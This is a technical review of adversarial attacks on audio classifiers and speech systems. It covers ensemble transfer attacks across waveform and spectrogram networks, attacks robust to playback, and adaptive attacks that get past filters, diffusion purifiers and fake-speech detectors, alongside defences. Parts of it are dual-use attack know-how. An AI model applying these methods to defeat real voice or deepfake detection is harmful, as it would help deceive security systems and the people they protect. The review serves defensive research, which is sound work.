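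In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared averaging scores, probabilities and losses on image networks. In one test, they attacked three networks together and tried the resulting perturbations on a fourth. The attack succeeded on 87.9% of images with averaged scores, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

A likely reason is that the gradient of a network's loss is small when the network is confident and correct. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%, their gradients are scaled by about 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging the losses therefore gives more weight to the network that the attack has already fooled. Averaging the scores instead scales both networks' gradients by the same factor.

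Sharing the factor does not make the networks equal. Suppose that raising one sample would increase the error through the waveform network with a slope of 3 and decrease it through the spectrogram network with a slope of 2. With equal weights the total is

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5,

so the attacker raises the sample, which helps the spectrogram network keep its correct answer. The network whose scores change more steeply wins most of these conflicts. Averaging can also hide a failure. If the correct label trails by 10 points in the waveform network and leads by 4 in the spectrogram network, it trails by 3 on average, but the spectrogram network still answers correctly.

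In Tian and colleagues' test with equal weights, success on the waveform ResNet-18 stayed at 96.1%, while success on the spectrogram ResNet-18 fell from 88.6% to 73.8%. (They describe this as a drop of 26.0%, but it is 14.8 percentage points, or 17% of the original rate.)

### Adapting the weight

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the Adaptive Inter-domain Ensemble attack (AIE), resets the weight at every step:

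1. Try one attack step against each network alone, and record the probabilities that the network then gives to the labels.
2. Try one step against both networks with equal weights, and record the combined probabilities.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the combined probabilities and each network's own. A network with a high similarity is getting its way in the joint attack.
4. Divide the spectrogram network's similarity by the waveform network's to get the ratio ρ, and set the weight for the real step to

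η = e^(k(ρ − 1)) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − 1))).

The constant k controls how strongly the weight reacts. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the exponent is −0.6, so

η = 0.549 / 1.549 ≈ 0.35.

The waveform network gets a weight of 0.35 and the spectrogram network 0.65. In the earlier example, the total slope becomes 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 2 = −0.25, so the attacker now lowers the sample.

The rule treats the two networks slightly differently. If the spectrogram network dominated to the same degree, ρ would be 1.25 and the waveform network would get 0.68, not 0.65. Tian and colleagues chose k = 3 because it gave the highest average success on UrbanSound8k, the dataset they used for their main results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

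They compare outputs rather than gradients because the cosine similarity between two gradients tends towards zero when the input has so many samples. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses gradients, but on images. It uses a matrix decomposition to extract directions that several networks' gradients share, and adjusts the networks' weights as the attack runs.

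The adjustment balanced the two audio networks so that the two sets of similarities almost coincided, whereas the waveform network usually dominated without it. But each step, as described, needs six gradient computations through a network, compared with two when the weights stay equal.

### What do 96.6% and 89.8% measure?

With the adaptive weight, Tian and colleagues report success rates of 96.6% on waveform input and 89.8% on spectrogram input. These are the rates on the two surrogates, whose gradients the attack used. Averaging their results for the other networks gives a different impression:

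| Networks tested | Equal weights | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Spectrogram ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Five other waveform networks | 36.0% | 36.5% |
| Five other spectrogram networks | 35.4% | 39.3% |

With the adaptive weight, the attack fooled each of the other waveform networks on three to nine more clips out of 1,000. Among the spectrogram networks, its success rate rose from 56.4% to 68.9% against ResNet-50, a deeper version of the surrogate, and by 0.6 to 3 percentage points against the other four. The adaptive weight thus mainly helped against the surrogate and ResNet-50. The attack had little effect on the adversarially trained networks, with success rates of 6.8% on waveforms and 6.1% on spectrograms.

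Tian and colleagues define the attack's goal as fooling both kinds of network with the same recording, but they report success rates for each network separately. Those rates only set limits on the share of perturbations that fooled both. That share is at least 96.6 + 89.8 − 100 = 86.4% for the two surrogates, between 31.5% and 62.6% for the two ResNet-50s, which the attacker did not use, and between zero and 40.3% for the two DenseNets.

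The study gives no single-surrogate results for these other networks, so we can't tell how much adding a waveform surrogate helps an attacker against an unknown spectrogram network, or whether the compromise between the two surrogates weakens the attack.

It also does not report an SNR, a listening test or a random-noise control. Tian and colleagues show waveforms and mel spectrograms of the attacked clips, which look similar to those from other attacks, but readers cannot tell from these pictures or from the limit of 0.01 per sample how audible the perturbations are.

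### How does momentum help a perturbation transfer?

The results above use MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that Dong and colleagues introduced for images. It resembles BIM, but each step follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its components' absolute values, ‖∇ₓL‖₁, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and Dong and colleagues found that perturbations transferred best with μ around 1.

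Suppose the scaled gradient for one sample is +3, −2, +3 and −2 over four steps. BIM moves the sample up, down, up and down, leaving it where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are +3, +1, +4 and +2, so the momentum attack raises the sample at every step.

Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3, an image network, and tested them on Inception v4. The plain iterative attack fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, one-step FGSM on 28.2% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. More iterations made the plain attack transfer worse, which they attribute to overfitting to peculiarities of Inception v3 that other networks don't share. Momentum helps reduce this overfitting by keeping the update direction steadier.

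They also acknowledge a simpler explanation. Steady steps add up to a perturbation with a larger Euclidean norm, which may itself help transfer. Ten steps of one-tenth of the limit give a perturbation about 10 dB louder if they never change sign than if their signs are random, and loudness strongly affected transfer in the earlier tests.

Tian and colleagues tried three refinements as well. NI-FGSM computes the gradient a little further along the direction in which the momentum is already heading, which *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes as looking ahead. VMI-FGSM uses gradients from 20 randomly altered copies of the current recording to steady the step. EMI-FGSM averages gradients at 11 points along the previous direction. The table gives averages for the five waveform and five spectrogram networks that were not surrogates, calculated from Tian and colleagues'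 results:

| Update | Waveform, equal weights | Waveform, adaptive | Spectrogram, equal weights | Spectrogram, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.0% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 36.5% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 43.2% |
| EMI-FGSM | 38.2% | 40.1% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The adaptive weight helps with every update, by 0.5 to 3.2 points on waveform networks and 3.9 to 6.8 on spectrogram networks. But switching from MI to EMI with equal weights gains 2.1 and 4.3 points respectively, slightly more than adding the adaptive weight to MI. The comparison includes no version without momentum, so it doesn't measure what momentum itself contributes on audio.

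*Time Shuffle*, by Deng and colleagues, provides a broader comparison on spoken commands, though with a single surrogate, BC-ResNet. Besides their own method, they tested six ways of making perturbations transfer better, such as adding noise, masking random stretches of time or rescaling the audio during the attack. All six raised the error rate on the waveform model Wav2KWS, from 43.0% for the basic attack to between 45.0% and 53.7%. Five of the six lowered the error rate on KWT, which reads spectrogram features, as BC-ResNet does. A method that helps a perturbation transfer to a model with a different kind of input may therefore make it less effective on a model with a similar input.

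Combining methods can also weaken an attack. Of the six methods, STA-MDCT, from *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023), worked best on Wav2KWS. It alters the recording's frequency content during the attack. When Deng and colleagues added phoneme-level shuffling to it, the model's error rate fell from 53.7% to about 44%.

### Do more surrogates help?

Tian and colleagues next attacked four networks at once: the waveform ResNet-18 and DenseNet, the spectrogram ResNet-18 and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. They compared AIE with SVRE, AdaEA and CWA, three ways of attacking several image networks together. Here are the averages for the networks that the attacks did not use, leaving out the adversarially trained ones, for which this test gives no results:

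| Attack | Three other waveform networks | Three other spectrogram networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.2% | 48.8% |
| SVRE | 45.4% | 54.4% |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 52.4% |
| CWA | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| AIE | 46.9% | 57.7% |

AIE comes first in both columns, but it leads the best rival by only 1.5 points on waveforms and 1.2 on spectrograms. AIE with two surrogates averaged 45.1% and 53.7%, respectively, on the same six networks, so doubling the surrogates to four added only about 2 and 4 points.

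The adaptive weight made more difference when the surrogates were unevenly split between waveform and spectrogram networks. With two waveform CNNs and one spectrogram network, the transformer, it raised the average on the four other spectrogram networks from 33.9% to 46.2% and the average on the three other waveform networks from 44.6% to 45.9%.

The choice of surrogates probably matters more than their number. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked singing, perturbations built jointly on two versions of WavLM succeeded only 57.1% of the time on a multilingual wav2vec model. The best pair combined models from two families with different pre-training tasks. Another mixed pair did badly because the gradients conflicted, and adding a third surrogate barely helped. All of these models take waveform samples as input, so the paper did not test transfer between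 waveform and spectrogram networks.

In speaker verification, the attack in the spectrum-transformation study raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate to 61.6% with two ResNet surrogates, 10 points higher than with one. An attacker with only one network can imitate an ensemble by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) reports that this improves the transfer of audio perturbations.

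### Joint attacks on speech

Tian and colleagues describe their work as the first aimed at fooling both waveform and spectrogram classifiers. However, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, had already attacked both kinds together. Their targets were detectors of fake speech: three ResNets, which read linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), MFCCs or log spectrograms, and RawNet, which reads the waveform. The attack altered fake recordings so that the detectors would accept them as genuine. The table shows how often it succeeded:

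| Surrogate | LFCC ResNet | MFCC ResNet | Spectrogram ResNet | RawNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC ResNet | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| MFCC ResNet | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Spectrogram ResNet | 96% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| RawNet | 64% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| All four together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The joint attack fooled all three ResNets every time, but its success rate on RawNet fell to 61%, from 100% when the attacker used RawNet alone. The three ResNets take closely related inputs, so together they influenced the perturbation more than RawNet did. This made the attack weaker against the waveform network, the reverse of what happened in Tian and colleagues' test. An adaptive weight might have corrected this, but no one appears to have tried it on these detectors.

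The joint perturbation was also louder, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 34.3 dB compared with 38.2 to 39.5 dB for the single-surrogate attacks, probably because its steps were twice as large. The printed SNR formula gives half the usual number of decibels. Doubling the reported values would imply perturbations smaller than a single step of the attack, so the researchers presumably used the usual formula.

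All the networks in the table read 64,600 samples. When the researchers cut the attacked recordings to 48,000 or 40,000 samples and gave them to RawNets trained on those lengths, the joint attack never succeeded. Perturbations computed on the original RawNet alone succeeded only 1% of the time, so the joint loss did not cause the failure. Waveform perturbations this quiet rarely transferred between versions of RawNet. Against ResNets trained on the shorter lengths, the joint attack still succeeded between 69% and 100% of the time.

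Every surrogate's perturbations fooled the spectrogram ResNet at least 98% of the time, but the study lacks the noise control needed to interpret these rates. In the 2025 benchmark, random noise alone reduced other spectrogram-based detectors to guessing.

More recent joint attacks have not been tested on spoken commands. A companion paper from Tian and colleagues' group, *Cross-representation transferable adversarial examples generation for audio classification* (2025), trains a generator on the combined losses of a waveform and a mel-spectrogram surrogate. It also reduces the disagreement between the surrogates' predictions and trains both surrogates on the generator's output to make them more robust. The paper reports better transfer than existing attacks, but on the same two datasets of street sounds and ships. No independent replication of either method appears to have been published.

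## Which network is harder to fool, and what weakens the attacks?

In the closest comparison available, a perturbation had to be three to five times as large to fool a waveform network as to fool a spectrogram network. That result comes from one architecture and one set of sounds, and there is less evidence on speech. Ordinary processing, such as added noise, removes most quiet perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the processing can often prepare for it.

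### One architecture with two inputs

The comparison is between the waveform and mel versions of the DenseNet in Subramanian and colleagues' 2019 test of sound events. The table gives the average SNR of the perturbations that fooled each version:

| Attack | Waveform version | Mel version | Ratio of perturbation amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 41.8 dB | 55.4 dB | 4.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 45.6 dB | 55.7 dB | 3.2 |

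Both attacks succeeded on at least about 98% of clips, so the versions differ mainly in how loud the perturbation had to be. The paper concludes only that raw-audio models "might be" more robust.

The Carlini-Wagner ratio is more trustworthy than DeepFool's. On the waveform version, DeepFool's perturbations were 3.8 dB louder than Carlini-Wagner's, yet the wrong label's average probability was only 52%, compared with 89% for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool therefore can't have found the smallest change that works, and part of its larger gap comes from a poor search. Carlini-Wagner may also have missed quieter perturbations.

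The gap also depends on the choice of spectrogram network. The mel DenseNet was the most accurate of the four mel networks but also the easiest to fool. Under Carlini-Wagner, the other three needed perturbations at 50.6 to 52.1 dB, which puts the waveform DenseNet only 5 to 6.5 dB ahead of them. Among the mel networks, architecture alone made a difference of up to 5 dB. Each DenseNet was trained only once, so we can't tell how much a second training run would change the result.

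The logarithm in the mel front end may explain some of the gap, because it makes a network sensitive to faint sounds in near-silence. The paper shows the spectrogram of only one example, a glockenspiel, where the Carlini-Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end. Training the same DenseNet on mel energies without the logarithm would test this explanation.

### Does the pattern hold on speech?

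Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, attacked five classifiers of spoken digits from Speech Commands. They ran 70 steps of PGD and let no sample change by more than 0.002, which keeps the SNR at 34 dB or higher for a word with an RMS of 0.1:

| Network | Input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | Mel spectrogram | 100% | 1% |
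| VGG-19 | Mel spectrogram | 100% | 2% |
| WideResNet | Mel spectrogram | 100% | 1% |
| DenseNet | Mel spectrogram | 100% | 5% |
| M5 | Waveform | 94% | 12% |

The waveform network, M5, again does best under attack, but not by much. The attack overturned at least 87% of its correct answers, compared with 95 to 99% for the spectrogram networks. M5 also has a different architecture from the other four, so its input may not be the reason. Because the attack fooled every network on most clips, these figures don't show how much louder a perturbation must be to fool M5. Repeating the test with several smaller limits on the perturbation would show that.

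The pattern doesn't hold for the four speech denoisers that Schwarzer and colleagues tested, some of which work on waveforms and others on spectrograms. Neither the type of input nor the size of the network explained which ones resisted the attack. Only Full-SubNet+ had some protection, because its gradients explode, growing so large on their way back through the layers that they no longer give the attacker a useful direction. The researchers expect attackers to get around this easily.

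### What do compression, resampling, noise and echo do?

Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, took successful attacks on the same five networks and processed the attacked clips in ten ways. The perturbations came from DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS, an older targeted attack, and had average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB. Every attacked clip had a wrong label before processing. This is what happened afterwards, averaged over the networks and attacks:

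| Processing | Clean clips: correct label kept | Attacked clips: attack's label survives | Attacked clips: correct label returns | Attacked clips: another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 320 kbps | 100% | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 99.9% | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| MP3 at 48 kbps | 94.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% |
| Resampling to 20 kHz and back | 91.9% | 47.9% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
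| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 85.8% | 42.4% | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 55.4% | 27.9% | 41.7% | 30.3% |
| White noise at 60 dB | 99.8% | 81.0% | 17.6% | 1.4% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 97.9% | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 86.7% | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Echo of a large hall | 82.9% | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% |

White noise at 20 dB restores the most labels, but it also makes the networks mislabel 13% of clean clips. Noise at 40 dB is the better choice unless attackers have altered more than about half of the clips. Good-quality MP3 compression does almost no harm to clean clips but barely weakens the attack.

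Noise at 40 dB has about three times the amplitude of a perturbation at 50 dB, so it can easily push a barely misclassified clip back to its correct label. This noise restored 76% of correct labels after DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, but only 51% after the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which gave the wrong label about twice as high a probability. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) likewise attributes the fragility of adversarial audio to the low power of the perturbation. It describes how WaveGuard uses this fragility to detect attacks on speech recognisers by checking whether processing a recording changes its transcript considerably, since the transcript of an ordinary recording hardly changes.

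Resampling the DenseNets' 32 kHz audio to 20 kHz and back, which removes everything above 10 kHz, restored the correct label on 97.6% of attacked clips for the waveform version and 72.4% for the mel version. The other three mel networks averaged about 18%, if all five networks count equally in the overall average. So although the attacks on the waveform DenseNet were louder, they depended heavily on high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues speculate that the mel scale gives those frequencies less weight. They also suggest that attacks on both DenseNets broke more easily because those attacks optimised the output probabilities rather than the raw scores.

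These percentages don't carry over directly to spoken commands. Speech Commands clips have a sampling rate of 16 kHz and contain nothing above 8 kHz, so resampling them to 20 kHz and back would remove nothing.

### What changes when a loudspeaker plays the attack?

When a loudspeaker plays an attacked recording, the microphone picks up

m = r ∗ (x + δ) + b,

where b is background noise, ∗ is convolution and r is the room's impulse response, meaning what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted a single click. The convolution adds up delayed copies of the sound, one for each path from the loudspeaker to the microphone. The loudspeaker and microphone filter the sound as well.

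A delay of one sample can remove most of a perturbation's effect. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 16,000 weights, an aligned perturbation changed the output by 0.16. If the recording starts one sample late, each change is multiplied by the weight next to the intended one, and if neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect typically falls to about 0.0013. At 16 kHz, a one-sample delay is the time sound takes to travel about two centimetres. A convolutional network tolerates delays better because its filters slide along the input, but layers whose filters move several samples at a time still depend on the alignment.

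The hall echo in the table is a simulation of this convolution, without a loudspeaker, a microphone or background noise. Only 4% of attacked clips kept the attack's label. However, those attacks made no allowance for echo, and an attacker can include it in the optimisation by averaging over many possible rooms and noises:

maximise over δ: E₍r,b₎ [ L(f(r ∗ (x + δ) + b), y) ],

where E is the average. The perturbation then has to work in rooms with different echoes, which usually makes it louder.

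Schwarzer and colleagues simulated an easier case, in which the attacker knows the room's impulse response. Hiding the perturbation was still difficult because the masking limit now applied to what the listener hears after the echo, so they had to find a δ whose echoed version r ∗ δ stayed below the thresholds. They could not reverse the echo exactly, because their room responses have no exact inverse. They tried Wiener deconvolution, an approximate inverse that avoids boosting frequencies the room nearly cancels, as well as gradient descent and a combination of the two. The attacks still made speech unintelligible, but they added the slight crackling mentioned earlier. This shows that playback attacks on denoisers are possible in principle, but not that they would work in an unknown room.

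### Why does a filter fail against an attacker who knows about it?

A defender usually can't keep a defence secret for long, because many defences are public software and a phone or smart speaker contains a copy. A test in which the attacker ignores the defence therefore measures only how fragile existing attacks are. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the perturbation to get past the defence.

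For a filter T placed in front of the network f, the attacker replaces L(f(x), y) with L(f(T(x)), y) and carries the gradient back through T, just as through a mel front end. If T removes high frequencies, the gradient guides the attack towards the frequencies that T lets through. Wu and colleagues tested five such filters on spoken digits, along with adversarial training and their own defence, AudioPure. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNeXt that reads mel spectrograms:

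| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 100 steps, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Average smoothing | 100% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Downsampling | 99% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Band-pass filter | 99% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% |

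The filters gave practically no protection. Against FAKEBOB, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the system, accuracy with a filter was 16 to 24%, compared with 21% without one. FAKEBOB requires no information about the filter, because the system's answers to its queries already reflect the filter's effect.

Some processing, such as rounding samples, gives no useful gradient. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress and the network looks robust. The attacker can instead round in the forward pass and compute the gradient as if the samples had not changed. Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) warn in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* that substitute gradients of this kind can easily break defences that only disrupt the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradients from several random draws.

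The noise and echo results in the previous table come from sound-event classification and involved no such adaptation. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that random noise protected speech denoisers moderately well, but they warn that adaptive attacks have defeated other defences and that safety-critical systems will need more sophisticated ones.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training changes the network's weights θ to solve

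min over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation that causes the largest error on a training clip, and the defender's outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this error is small. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of clips, updates the weights on the attacked clips with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the solution.

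Adversarial training adds no extra component to the finished network, so an ordinary white-box attack already takes the defence into account. In the table, it raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 1% to 71%, with no visible loss of accuracy on clean digits. Wu and colleagues trained with ten steps of PGD, and testing with only ten would have given an accuracy of 86%.

The column with the Euclidean limit gives the network's accuracy, 65%, under a kind of attack that its training did not include. The limit of 0.253 is 0.002 × √16,000, so on a one-second clip it allows every change that the per-sample limit allows, as well as larger changes concentrated in fewer samples.

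Sallo and colleagues tested six image networks with four kinds of spectrogram on two datasets of environmental sound. They trained the networks on adversarial examples, each made with a single FGSM step to save time. When changes to the spectrogram were kept within a fixed limit, six attacks had an average fooling score of between 49% and 59% after this training, while the attacks had exceeded 90% on the original networks. With no limit, they exceeded 90% again, but the perturbations had to be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before.

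Accuracy on clean sounds fell by 6.9 to 29.1 percentage points, if the paper's "drop ratio" means points. The spoken-digit network may have avoided this drop because its task was easier and its perturbation limit small, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. The low success rates on adversarially trained networks in Tian and colleagues' study are weaker evidence of robustness, because that attack did not use those networks' gradients.

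### Purifying speech with a diffusion model

AudioPure cleans the recording before the classifier receives it. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound by removing the noise in small steps. Given a possibly attacked recording x, AudioPure first adds random noise z:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z.

The constant ᾱₙ is close to 1 for small n and falls as n grows, so a larger n means more noise. The diffusion model then removes noise in n steps and passes the result to the classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the model restores the speech without it. By default, Wu and colleagues used three of the 200 steps in DiffWave, a diffusion model for waveforms.

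The best number of steps depends on how large a perturbation the defender expects. These are accuracies under an adaptive PGD attack with ten steps:

| Limit per sample | No purification | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

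One step works best against the quietest attack but fails completely against one that is 18 dB louder. With ten steps, the noise also destroys some of the speech, and the model can't always restore the right digit.

AudioPure also helped the waveform network M5, raising its accuracy under attack from 12% to 70%. With the same defence, the four spectrogram networks reached 79 to 85%, so M5 lost its small lead.

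The researchers also tried purifying the mel spectrogram rather than the waveform, using a diffusion model designed for images. Under the Euclidean limit, accuracy was 49%, compared with 84% for the waveform purifier. They suggest that the spectrogram contains too little information, but they trained the image model themselves and used a ready-made waveform model, so the gap may also come from a difference in model quality.

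The attacker in these tests backpropagated through the noise and every denoising step, and averaging over random draws made little difference. The 84% figure therefore meets the standard of an adaptive test, but it is only an upper limit on the true robustness. *DiffAttack*, published later in 2023 and developed on images, beat earlier adaptive attacks on diffusion purification by a large margin. It adds an error term at intermediate denoising steps, so the attacker can disrupt the reconstruction directly instead of relying only on the classifier's final output.

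Randomised smoothing avoids this dependence on the best known attack. The system classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that label, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Because the system estimates p from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

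With AudioPure and σ = 0.5, Wu and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 40% of clips within a radius of 0.25, about the limit used in the attacks, and on 21% within a radius of 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 would be 14 dB louder than speech with an RMS of 0.1, which helps explain why accuracy was only 45% even at a radius of zero.

### What have newer purifiers added?

Recent work on speech has moved to speaker verification and deepfake detection. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, took AudioPure apart to find out which stage protects the system. Their target, ECAPA-TDNN, reads a form of log spectrogram. A momentum attack with 50 steps raised its equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. These are the rates after one purification step:

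| What the purifier does | Genuine recordings | Attacked recordings | Processing time per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise and removes it | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 s |
| Only adds noise | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 s |
| Only scales the recording | 1.25% | 69.35% | 0.007 s |

The noise did almost all the work, and the denoising took about ten times as long for a gain of 0.2 points. Another result from their tests points the same way. They describe the purifier from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) as denoising attacked speech without adding noise first, and it left average error rates of 13 to 19%, against about 3.5% for AudioPure. (The 2023 paper itself describes a stage that adds noise.)

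However, the attacker in these comparisons ignored the purifier, so the result resembles the earlier finding that white noise disrupts quiet perturbations. It doesn't establish that noise alone would match AudioPure against an attacker who averages over the noise. Bai and colleagues instead train a small network to choose noise that suits each recording. With this method, the error rate on genuine recordings was 1.75%, and processing took 0.014 seconds per second of audio. They report that the learned noise also improves robustness when the attacker has the purifier's architecture and weights.

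Deepfake detectors present a different problem, because strong purification can remove the faint artefacts that give a fake away. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify strongly only when a recording looks suspicious:

1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's score moves.
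2. If the score moves less than a threshold set on unattacked recordings, give the detector the original.
3. Otherwise, purify the recording strongly and give the detector the result.

Like WaveGuard, the method exploits the fragility of adversarial perturbations. Light purification shifts the score of an attacked recording much more than that of an unattacked one. Kayhan and Yan report that the method protects three detectors better than nine other defences do, with almost no effect on unattacked recordings.

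Their main tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. An adaptive attacker could penalise the score shift itself,

L_attack(x + δ) + λ · |s(x + δ) − s(P(x + δ))|,

where L_attack is low when the detector accepts the fake, s is the detector's score, P is the light purification and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If minimising this sum produces a fake that the detector accepts and whose score barely moves, the recording passes unpurified. The purifier also changes only the magnitudes of the STFT and reuses the attacked recording's phase, so an attack on a waveform detector might hide part of its perturbation there. Kayhan and Yan report that their defence remains effective against an attacker who knows it, but as with AudioPure, a stronger adaptive attack could lower that estimate.
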